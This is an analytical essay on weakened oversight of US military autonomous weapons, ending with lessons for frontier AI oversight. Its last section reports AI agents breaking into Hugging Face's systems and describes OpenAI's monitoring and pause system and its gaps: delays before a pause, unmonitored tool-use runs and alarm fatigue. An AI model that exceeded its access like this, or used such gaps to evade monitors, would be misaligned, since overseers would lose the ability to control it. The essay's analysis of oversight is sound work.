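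If a service updated a weapon's software as quickly as engineers rewrote that of the AI-flown X-62A, someone would have to decide which changes counted as modifications that lawyers should review. The directive requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those that the panel approved. Engineers would probably make that judgement first, and lawyers who relied on it would review only the changes that the engineers had noticed.

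### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts think the written rules matter less than what crews do every day. In 2021 they compared 28 air-defence systems from around the world and examined accidents including the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns. They found that as software took over detecting, tracking and ranking targets, operators went from doing that work to supervising it. During an attack, an operator often has only a few seconds to approve or cancel a shot.

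Bode and Watts argue that such a veto counts as control only if the person understands how the system chooses targets and where it fails, knows enough about the situation outside, and can question the system's choice before it is too late. The crews in their accident cases lacked at least one of these. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown did not understand, or did not remember, what the launchers would do. The crew that killed the two men in the Tornado had little chance to question the label on the screen.

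Their broader claim is that standards form through practice. No government announced that a few seconds' veto was enough, but crews worked that way for decades. When diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, many took it for granted that air defences were acceptable. The American exemption for supervised air defence fits this account, since it relies on a supervisor without specifying how much time or knowledge the supervisor must have.

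Defenders of these systems reply that a ballistic missile allows only a few seconds to respond. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a law article, notes that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon already covers "mundane platforms" that have existed for decades, and it warns against "phantom concerns" based on misunderstandings of military operations. On this view, the long history of air defence is a reason for confidence.

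History also makes it hard to identify a better standard from which current practice has declined. On the night of 11 July 1943, Allied gunners at Sicily shot down 23 of 144 American transport aircraft that were bringing in their own paratroopers. The gunners had just been through a German air raid, and the transports were flying low over them in the dark. People aimed every gun, but this did not protect the aircrews, because the gunners did not know who was overhead.

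Bode and Watts also chose cases in which control had failed. When a supervisor notices a false track and cancels the shot, there is usually no investigation, so their sample can't show how often such vetoes work. The standard also moved in both directions. After 2003 the Air Force took the decision to fire away from Patriot crews, and the Army taught its operators to question the computer.

They are persuasive on the narrower point that a rule requiring a person at the console can be met by someone who has neither the time nor the knowledge to disagree with the machine, as Hawley complained about the Patriot. Their claim that standards have fallen over time is weaker, because nobody measured how well earlier crews understood what they were shooting at.

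### The argument over definitions in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Annett and Giordano, two researchers at the Pentagon's National Defense University, had suggested a revision every two or three years. They also wanted a common vocabulary, because a system may be autonomous in one function, such as sorting images, without being autonomous as a whole. According to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

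Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later about the risks to troops and allies if the department shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. He also warned that if a friendly-fire accident could make the United States lose its bases in another country, an enemy would have a reason to cause one by tampering with a hastily fielded weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He asked for answers by 26 June.

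Researchers disagreed about what the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although the choice of target increasingly happens in software that combines sensor data and assigns weapons. It proposed a definition that includes any software able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs in a missile or a command post. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, preferred to update the existing terms. Those terms depend on who selects the target, which becomes hard to determine when a person picks from a machine's list.

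An officer might approve each of 50 targets proposed by software after ten seconds. If approving counts as selecting, the system is semi-autonomous and skips the senior review. But if the officer in practice accepts whatever the software proposes, the software has done the selecting. The same equipment could be classified either way depending on how carefully the officer works, which its design documents can't show.

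The war with Iran made the issue pressing. NOTUS relayed reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude had helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. It also reported that American forces had mistakenly struck a girls' school, which old data reportedly labelled as a military site. That rate of one attack every 86 seconds doesn't by itself show that people rushed, because many teams work at once, and no one has shown that AI caused the mistake at the school. But even if AI had proposed that target, a directive that exempts weapons whose targets people have approved would not have required a senior review of the software.

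A wider definition would also suddenly create a long queue for a review process that handled no weapons in its first decade, because much of the military's planning software helps to choose targets in some way. Officials might respond by approving systems in bulk. The CSIS proposal would work only if the department also specified which software changes were too small to need review and gave the reviewers enough staff.

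### Certification and minimum decision times

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to strengthen the rules by requiring that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the minimum, and defensive systems that must act quickly would be exempt.

A five-second minimum would mean that no one had to approve a target the instant it appeared. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had between almost ten seconds and a minute, so the minimum would have changed nothing. The exemption would also leave out most of the systems that supplied the evidence about hurried supervisors. A fixed time is easier to write into law and to check afterwards than the things the crew lacked, such as knowledge of the software's known faults.

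The group's other proposal addresses that gap better. Before awarding a contract, the Pentagon would have to certify that an AI system met standards for robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. The evidence would include a model card, a standard document that lists the system's training data, the known ways it fails and the uses it is suitable for. The group points out that a model trained on overhead images of Houston may do badly in Russia or Germany, where the land looks different. With the model card, a commander would at least know to ask whether the training data suited the location.

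Ding's argument that accidents begin in development supports this emphasis on early decisions. The weakness of certifying a system before a contract is that most of the information comes from the seller, and typical users have not yet tried the system in realistic conditions. Certification could therefore add to operational testing but not replace it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal 2026 takes a step in this direction by requiring the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses.

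### What Congress has proposed

A directive is the Pentagon's own policy, and the Pentagon can change it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of it into a draft of the annual defence authorisation act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions. They would:

- write the senior review and the requirement for human judgement into law
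- require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control
- make weapons keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets
- create a central collection of data on failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses
- forbid the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The incident collection may prove the bill's most useful provision. Much of the evidence about automated weapons comes from the few accidents that killed people. With a record of near misses, investigators could also count the cases in which a supervisor caught the error, which would help settle the dispute over Bode and Watts's argument. As NOTUS noted, the bill still does not precisely define "appropriate" human judgement, although its duties to allow supervision and manual control make the term somewhat more concrete.

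The draft follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. It also borrows from another bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Reed is a former Army officer and Kelly a former Navy test pilot, so people with military training helped write these provisions, though they did so as legislators. The senators also assigned the independent test office to check that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies, the same year the Pentagon asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

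The bill would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. The head of that command would be the main operational test authority for such systems, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. The officer responsible for putting robots into wide use would then also run their trials, much as the services did before 1983. Combining these roles is less risky if the independent director keeps the power to approve test plans and report to Congress. PolicyRisk also lists rules on testing and human oversight that would apply before prototyping, earlier than the senior review begins today.

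The House passed its own version of the defence act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A text from the House Armed Services Committee had included sections on updating the policy for autonomous systems and on reporting AI incidents. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the Senate version by its bill number.

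The Senate provisions had apparently not become law by early December 2026. A Pentagon memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, still treated congressional approval of the new command as uncertain and noted that the defence secretary could delegate his existing powers if no legislation passed. The memo also set a deadline of 4 December for instructing the services on career fields for robotics. If the services create these fields, operators of autonomous systems will have their own credentials and promotion paths, as drone pilots have had for more than a decade.

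## What happened when professional checks were cut or bypassed

New robotics career fields would give another group of specialists a say in how the military uses autonomous weapons. For the previous eighteen months, though, the Pentagon's civilian leaders had mostly reduced the influence of existing groups. They cut the independent test office and moved much of the control over drones away from the services. This makes 2025 and 2026 a rough test of what those groups contributed. If they mainly caused delay, weapons should now reach troops sooner without becoming more dangerous, but if they were catching faults, more faults should now get through.

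### The order to shrink the test office

Congress had created the independent test office because it doubted that the services would judge their own weapons honestly. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), gave the Pentagon seven days to send dismissal notices to the other civilians and end all contractor support. The office's senior leaders went on leave immediately, and Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, took over.

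Hegseth's stated reasons were efficiency and speed. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of deploying the best weapons quickly, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. That was roughly four-fifths of the office's budget, which was about $377 million according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. The Pentagon later acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, had been involved in the review. Lawmakers were still asking for the analysis behind it in August 2026, in a letter released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

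Published figures for the office's staff before the cut differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times (2025) reported 94 people in all. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) estimated that there were also 100 to 200 contract staff. If the office had 94 staff of its own and Hegseth's order removed all the contractors, the workforce fell by 76% to 84%.

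Many of those contractors worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a government-funded nonprofit research centre that supplied technical specialists and managed the Pentagon's raw test data. Its president told staff in June 2025 that he had received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the test office. GAO found that the remaining officials had trouble accessing the data for about two months, while some were also doing the work of colleagues who had left. By the time of GAO's report in June 2026, IDA was supporting the office under contract again.

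Former officials mostly thought the cut was a mistake. Robert Behler, a test pilot who ran the office in Trump's first term, said 30 people could not do everything the law requires. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, wanted someone independent to tell him whether a weapon had been properly tested, because programme managers and manufacturers might not. His opinion carries some weight because the office had criticised programmes he was responsible for. But Frank Kendall, who held LaPlante's job before becoming Air Force secretary, called the office "burdensome" as well as useful. He said its scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back might make some sense.

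### What the smaller office could no longer do

The cut was partly reversed. GAO counted 45 civilian posts in January 2026, up from 30 the previous June. By January, cyber testing, which had fallen from 10 posts to 5, was back to 9, but land warfare, which had fallen from 19 to 4, had only 5.

The office also dropped about a third of the programmes on its oversight list, going from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The list had not fallen below 237 in the previous four years. Even so, the work per person rose, from about 2.5 programmes for each civilian actually in post before the cut to about 3.8 for each civilian position by early 2026.

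Action officers, who each follow a set of weapons through testing, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. One such field was electronic warfare. Many drones depend on a radio link and satellite navigation, and an enemy can jam either, so an official who doesn't understand jamming may approve a trial that doesn't include it. The officers also had less access to secure rooms, which made it harder to follow classified weapons.

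The office also lost seniority. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal to two-star generals in dealings with the services, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The reorganisation abolished those posts and gave the work to action officers on top of their existing jobs. Testers depend on persuading people who can overrule them, and a general can more easily ignore someone several grades below.

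These action officers have an interest in saying that the office needs more people, just as pilots have an interest in saying that drones need pilots. But the counts of posts and programmes do not depend on their opinions, and nobody at the Pentagon seems to have disputed them. The shrinking list is harder to interpret. Some programmes left it because they had finished testing, or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and losing those did no harm. Others left because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office gave the example of the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, one of the Army's highest priorities, which is meant to supplement or replace part of the Black Hawk helicopter fleet.

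The most worrying gap had opened before the cuts, in oversight of the middle tier of acquisition, a Pentagon fast track that lets programmes skip many of the usual steps. Congress had given the test office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch these programmes more closely, but in February 2026 the office was following only 15 of about 110. The action officers feared that the services might choose the fast track to avoid legally required testing. GAO reported this as a concern but gave no example of a service doing it.

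The May 2025 reorganisation did not change the law on operational testing. The law guarantees that the director can report to the secretary and to Congress, but it did not guarantee him enough staff to gather the information for those reports. Congress tried to fix this in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to carry out his duties. The appropriators also wanted a report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not sent one by May 2026.

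### The end of the public test reports

By 31 July 2026 the test office had taken all of its unclassified annual reports off its website. In a letter of 12 August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on the Senate and House armed services committees, asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain why they were removed (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

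LaPlante had said a year earlier that when the office publishes its findings, the press picks them up and Congress pays attention, which gives the service a reason to fix the weapon. He doubted that the Air Force's own test centre had enough clout to get faults fixed without that pressure. If he is right, taking down the reports weakened the office in a way that adding staff would not fix.

It is less clear that the removal was illegal. The legal provision the two lawmakers quote requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified or restricted report. It does not mention a website, so the Pentagon could perhaps obey it without publishing the findings. Warren and Norcross reply that Congress has always intended the reports to be public and that the department understood this for 40 years.

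### The office for responsible AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviewed the Pentagon's "responsible AI" effort, which aims to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. It found that the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. At that time the Pentagon listed 378 uses of AI. The services and agencies do most of the daily work of checking these systems, but the division was supposed to help them.

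The council in which the services and agencies share such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter, according to a summary of GAO's findings in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that others could have helped with. The lapse began before Hegseth took office, and the officials responsible blamed other priorities, such as a guide to generative AI. It is part of a longer history of neglect and is poor evidence about the effects of his cuts.

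GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said none of their system's requirements matched the department's own principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. Ten selected systems can't represent all 378, but the answers suggest that the principles often had little effect on what the department required.

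These officials are much weaker gatekeepers than the testers. Their authority rests largely on memoranda and strategies, which new leaders can rewrite. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the chief AI office, which includes their division, down a level, so it no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then expanded the meaning of "responsible AI" to include using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses. The department has accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staffing.

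### Going round the services

Hegseth also changed who controls drones. In July 2025 he told colonels and Navy captains to enable buying, testing and training with small drones, aiming for wide use by the end of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs Widespread Use Of Expendable Drones By End Of 2026*. He wrote that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes", as SOFX, a special-operations news site, reported. People don't expect a qualified pilot to supervise a grenade or a safety board to investigate one that fails, so calling a drone a munition takes it out of the pilots' jurisdiction.

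President Trump's order of 5 June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), applied similar reasoning to AI. It required a new version of the directive on autonomous weapons, blamed the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations for slow adoption, and called for the most advanced commercial models to be available "without delay". It also told agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company could disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on, which removed the supplier as a possible check. The order still called for standard test methods within 120 days and, if there was money, a test range for AI. But it assigned the writing of these methods to the defence secretary, through the head of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence, and did not mention the Pentagon's own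 test office.

On 29 June Hegseth went further and created a single manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the deputy defence secretary. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) puts small and medium drones, ground robots, most unmanned boats, swarming software and anti-drone weapons under this person. The manager can direct the services' budgets for these systems and can also:

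- set the safety certification standards for them
- oversee their operational testing
- decide when they are ready for mass production
- halt the fielding of any of them, as far as the law allows

So one official buys the robots, decides how safe they must be and judges whether they have passed, in an office whose founding memorandum describes speed of execution as "paramount". Congress created the independent test office to end an arrangement much like this one. The largest existing programmes, however, stay outside the portfolio, and the law on testing them still applies. The manager can also halt fielding, a power that in one respect goes further than the independent director's. A major programme cannot enter full production until the director has approved its test plan and reported on the results, but the Pentagon may still buy a weapon that the director has criticised. The manager may,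 however, be reluctant to halt a programme for which they are also responsible. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the heads of the services sit on the executive board that advises the manager, but the memorandum does not provide a seat for the test director.

Under the order, the Air Force keeps the aircraft that pilots care about most, the Reaper and the service's drone wingmen, because they are too large for the manager's portfolio. Small drones and unmanned boats were easier to take from the services because they had never had strong defenders there.

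The services responded by reorganising too. In August the Navy appointed its own manager for robotic systems and blamed "fragmented" practices for years of slow delivery, according to the U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026). On 2 October, two days after Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) reported that the Army had set up its own. Schneider's account of service rivalry would predict this, since a service that might lose control of a technology has a reason to organise around it. But the services may just have been following the secretary's lead, and the Navy says its manager will work alongside the Pentagon's.

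### A command, and perhaps a profession

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command at a Marine base in Virginia on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will have "service-like authorities". The phrase usually means a command can buy its own equipment and train its own people, as US Special Operations Command does. An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. Its leaders are Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs trader who had been running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems.

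The command does not yet exist in law, because a new combatant command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. After the instructions on robotics career fields, due on 4 December, the project's memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, set three more deadlines:

- 31 December 2026: talks with Congress about the command's powers
- 7 January 2027: the Pentagon's choice of commander goes to the president
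- 1 October 2027: the command begins initial operations

If Congress does not act, Hegseth could probably delegate enough power to coordinate drone units and some purchases, but a later secretary could revoke it with a memo.

In an open letter in October, West and Strasiser said they would judge success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a working solution that the military can produce in quantity, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but their measure is adoption speed, so a weapon that troops receive quickly would count as a success before anyone knew how often it failed.

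The career fields may matter more than the headquarters in the long run, because they could be the start of a new profession that could make robots safer. Hawley found that Patriot operators moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Someone who spends fifteen years with autonomous systems would have time to learn how they fail, and could rise high enough to be heard on the subject. The Air Force's drone pilots also got a career field, but their chances of promotion stayed poor for years. A separate command might prevent that.

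A robotics profession would also have its own bias. Scharre's argument about officers who identify with their specialty applies equally to people whose careers depend on robots. They would have reason to blame the operator for an accident or to dismiss a cautious commander as old-fashioned. In the 1950s, an admiral who was eager to have the QH-50 drone did the program more harm than the aviators who disliked it.

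### Ukraine's separate drone service

Hegseth said the command was based partly on a lesson from Ukraine, the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". In February 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a branch separate from Ukraine's army, navy and air force. Robert Brovdi, its commander since June 2025, was a grain trader before the Russian invasion and built up one of the best-known drone units during the war.

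Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war for two years when it founded its drone branch, and volunteers and ordinary brigades had already worked out how to use cheap drones in large numbers. The branch gave them an organization and a chain of command. The United States is setting up the headquarters first and plans to create the specialists afterwards. Ukraine's army brigades also still have their own drone units, whereas the American plan is to bring scattered efforts together under one commander.

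Ukraine's example supports the claim that a new organisation led by people from outside the established professions can adopt drones very quickly, but it offers little evidence about safety. Ukraine publishes nothing comparable to the American Class A rate, and its drones are often so cheap that losing one hardly counts as an accident. A country fighting for survival may also sensibly accept risks that a country at peace would not. The comparison with the United States is also loose, because Ukraine had no large corps of drone pilots with a stake in how things were done, so its new branch had fewer established interests to bypass.

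### The case that delay costs lives

Supporters of the changes make a serious argument that delays also endanger soldiers, who go without a weapon's protection while they wait for it. In November 2025 Hegseth told the National War College that the Pentagon would accept more risk in buying weapons so that troops would face less in combat, according to Defense News. The following September he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). GAO, which was critical of the cuts, had also called the Pentagon "alarmingly slow" in delivering new weapons, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*.

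Suppose a device that stops attacking drones would save two soldiers a month during a war, and a full trial would delay it by six months. The delay would lead to twelve deaths, so the trial is worthwhile only if it prevents more than twelve deaths from faults that nobody would otherwise have found in time. In peacetime, the same delay would cause no deaths. The argument for speed is therefore strongest during a war and for simple equipment that fails harmlessly, such as a small reconnaissance drone, and weakest for weapons that can hit their own side, such as an air-defence battery that could shoot down a friendly jet.

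The argument also depends on testers having caused the delay, and the evidence for that is thin. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of leading companies, which bring testers in early, test repeatedly and get feedback from users throughout. The policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. Late testing finds faults when they are expensive to fix, which can make the testing look like the cause of the delay. If so, the Pentagon needed testers sooner, and cutting them would save less time than it appears to. In one small example, a careful safety arrangement saved the AI-flown F-16 programme at least a year.

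Kendall's remark that the office was burdensome suggests that it could be trimmed. But the Pentagon has not published an estimate of how many months the office added to any weapon's schedule, and it did not plan to assess how its wider workforce cuts affected productivity, according to GAO findings reported by Defense One (2026). Critics can't show that the cut caused deaths, but supporters also can't show that it saved time without such figures.

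### Why accidents may not show yet

The loss of oversight is well documented, but harm to troops is not. The office has fewer people, follows fewer programmes, lacks expertise in at least one important field and no longer makes its findings public. As Defense News pointed out, GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the smaller office had missed.

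It would be surprising if the cuts to testing had already caused a visible failure. Many weapons that went through testing in 2025 and 2026 will not be in wide use for years. The Patriot had been in service for 19 years before it shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq. Serious faults are also rare. If the testing office used to find a serious fault that everyone else had missed in one of every fifty programmes, the 92 programmes that disappeared from its list would contain about two such faults. The jets lost over Kuwait and near the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 are not evidence either way, because the known facts do not suggest that either case involved a weapon whose tests had been skipped.

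The cuts have also made faults harder to see. GAO warned of "undocumented shortfalls", which would not appear in any statistics. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the test office, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "No testers, no failures." A few years without reported failures would therefore be weaker evidence of safety now than before 2025.

A rise in accidents would also be hard to interpret. The military is buying far more drones and has been using them in a war with Iran, and both would raise the number of accidents even if testing had stayed the same. A better comparison would match programmes that left the oversight list with similar ones that stayed on it, and count the faults found after each weapon reached troops. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that the office dropped the safest programmes. They would also need its findings on the programmes it kept,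 the kind of information that was in the annual reports.

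## What the military record predicts for experts who oversee frontier AI

The Pentagon's test office lost most of its staff in 2025, although an act of Congress protects its existence. No such law protects most of the experts who check frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. Many of them work for the companies that build the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and those companies decide how much time the experts get and whether to take their advice.

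People in the field already borrow from older safety professions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats aviation and nuclear power as standards to work towards. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, wants the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Pilots and missile crews are a less flattering comparison because they sometimes misjudged the machines and had careers to protect. The predictions below are inferences from the military cases. The events of 2026 are only a first test of them, and much of what outsiders know about those events comes from the companies or from people who fell out with them.

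### Four groups of experts

- Safety staff inside the companies test models, write safety reports and watch how models behave in use. They resemble the armed services' own test agencies, which reported to a chief who usually wanted the weapon.
- Outside evaluators, such as the independent organisation METR, examine models and incidents with whatever access a company grants.
- Government institutes test models before release. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).
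- AI researchers design and train the models. They are the closest counterpart to pilots, because software has begun to do their work.

### Researchers whose work the models now do

The Air Force kept landing Reapers by hand for nine years after the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer ordered automatic landing. If AI researchers behaved like those pilots, they would insist on personally doing tasks that models do well, and they would justify this as caution.

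So far they have done nearly the opposite. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the work Claude led may have been the easier part. But even half that share would be a fast hand-over in six months. The Air Force controlled who could land its aircraft, but no rule reserves AI research for people. A researcher who directs several models also gets more done, much as Blair and Helms's enterprising surgeons did with their robots.

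AI researchers may behave more like Admiral Burke, who rushed the QH-50 drone onto his destroyers, than like the pilots. Scharre borrowed from psychology the idea that people ignore information that puts them at odds with a group they depend on. This idea predicts that pilots will doubt drones because their standing depends on flying from a cockpit, and that AI researchers will play down the danger of AI models because their standing depends on those models.

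Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's models, wrote in the newsletter Transformer that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" (Bengio, 2026). He used to tell himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. One person's account is weak evidence about a whole field, and some evidence points the other way. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

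That letter is the closest parallel so far to a pilots' objection, since automated research threatens the signatories' own jobs. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, could also be suspected of serving researchers' self-interest. It would let the government make companies keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a ban would protect researchers' jobs whether or not it made anyone safer.

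An experiment could separate the two motives. Companies could plant known errors in research that models lead, have people review some of it and other models review the rest, and count the errors each group misses. If people catch errors that the models miss, the rule is worth keeping.

### People who trust the monitor

The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly jets in 2003 had learned to trust their computer too much. People who supervise AI could make a similar mistake, because AI companies now use software to monitor their models, and people mostly see what that software flags.

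In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then rebuilt its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new arrangement:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text.
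2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which study the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
3. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light.
4. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

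The last step handles doubt better than the Patriot's automatic mode did, because an OpenAI team that can't decide is supposed to stop the run. Still, up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, so most of an hour-long delay would come before the order. OpenAI has also taken people out of the most urgent decision. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if the monitor finds that a model has got online, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

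Operators can also trust a system too much when it gives no warning. The *Gettysburg*'s crew didn't know that their friend-or-foe equipment had failed, so nothing warned them to doubt the screen. Before August, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which models used tools, and an unmonitored run produces no alerts whether or not it is safe.

Too many false alarms would cause the reverse problem. Suppose the system pages the teams 20 times a week and one alert in a thousand is real. A real alert would come about once a year, after roughly a thousand false ones, and by then the people on call would be used to dismissing them.

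Ordinary users are probably the most likely to defer to the model. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a long session, the user can review the case and decide whether the model should continue, according to IT Brief New Zealand. That user wants the work finished and may never have seen a model misbehave, much like the inexperienced soldiers the Army put in key Patriot positions. If the military record is a guide, users will let the model continue too often. OpenAI could check this by having specialists review a sample of those decisions.

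### Testers without a law behind them

Congress created the Pentagon's test director because the services' own testers worked for the people who wanted the weapons. This history predicts that in-house testers at AI companies will get less time than they need, and that those who object will have little protection.

Some evidence from OpenAI fits what the military record predicts. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that eight staff members and outside testers said in April 2025 that they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take months. They had been given six months for GPT-4. Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October 2026 and argued in *The Atlantic* that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*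 (2026) quotes his view that releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

Around the start of October, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that the researchers also said colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers, according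 to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, but their letter has no legal force.

Robinson blames the culture more than any missing rule, which doesn't quite match the prediction. The Patriot's history partly supports him, since a rule requiring a person at the console did not ensure that the person was competent. But a law can at least help bad news get past people who would rather not report it, as it did with the Sergeant York gun.

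California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, already provides some legal backing. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise certain risks. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), how the state carries out the law will affect AI policy across the country and abroad. OpenAI has published one document on how it meets such legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes some practices that go beyond them. Comparing the two could be a first step in finding out which of the company's checks are easiest to drop.

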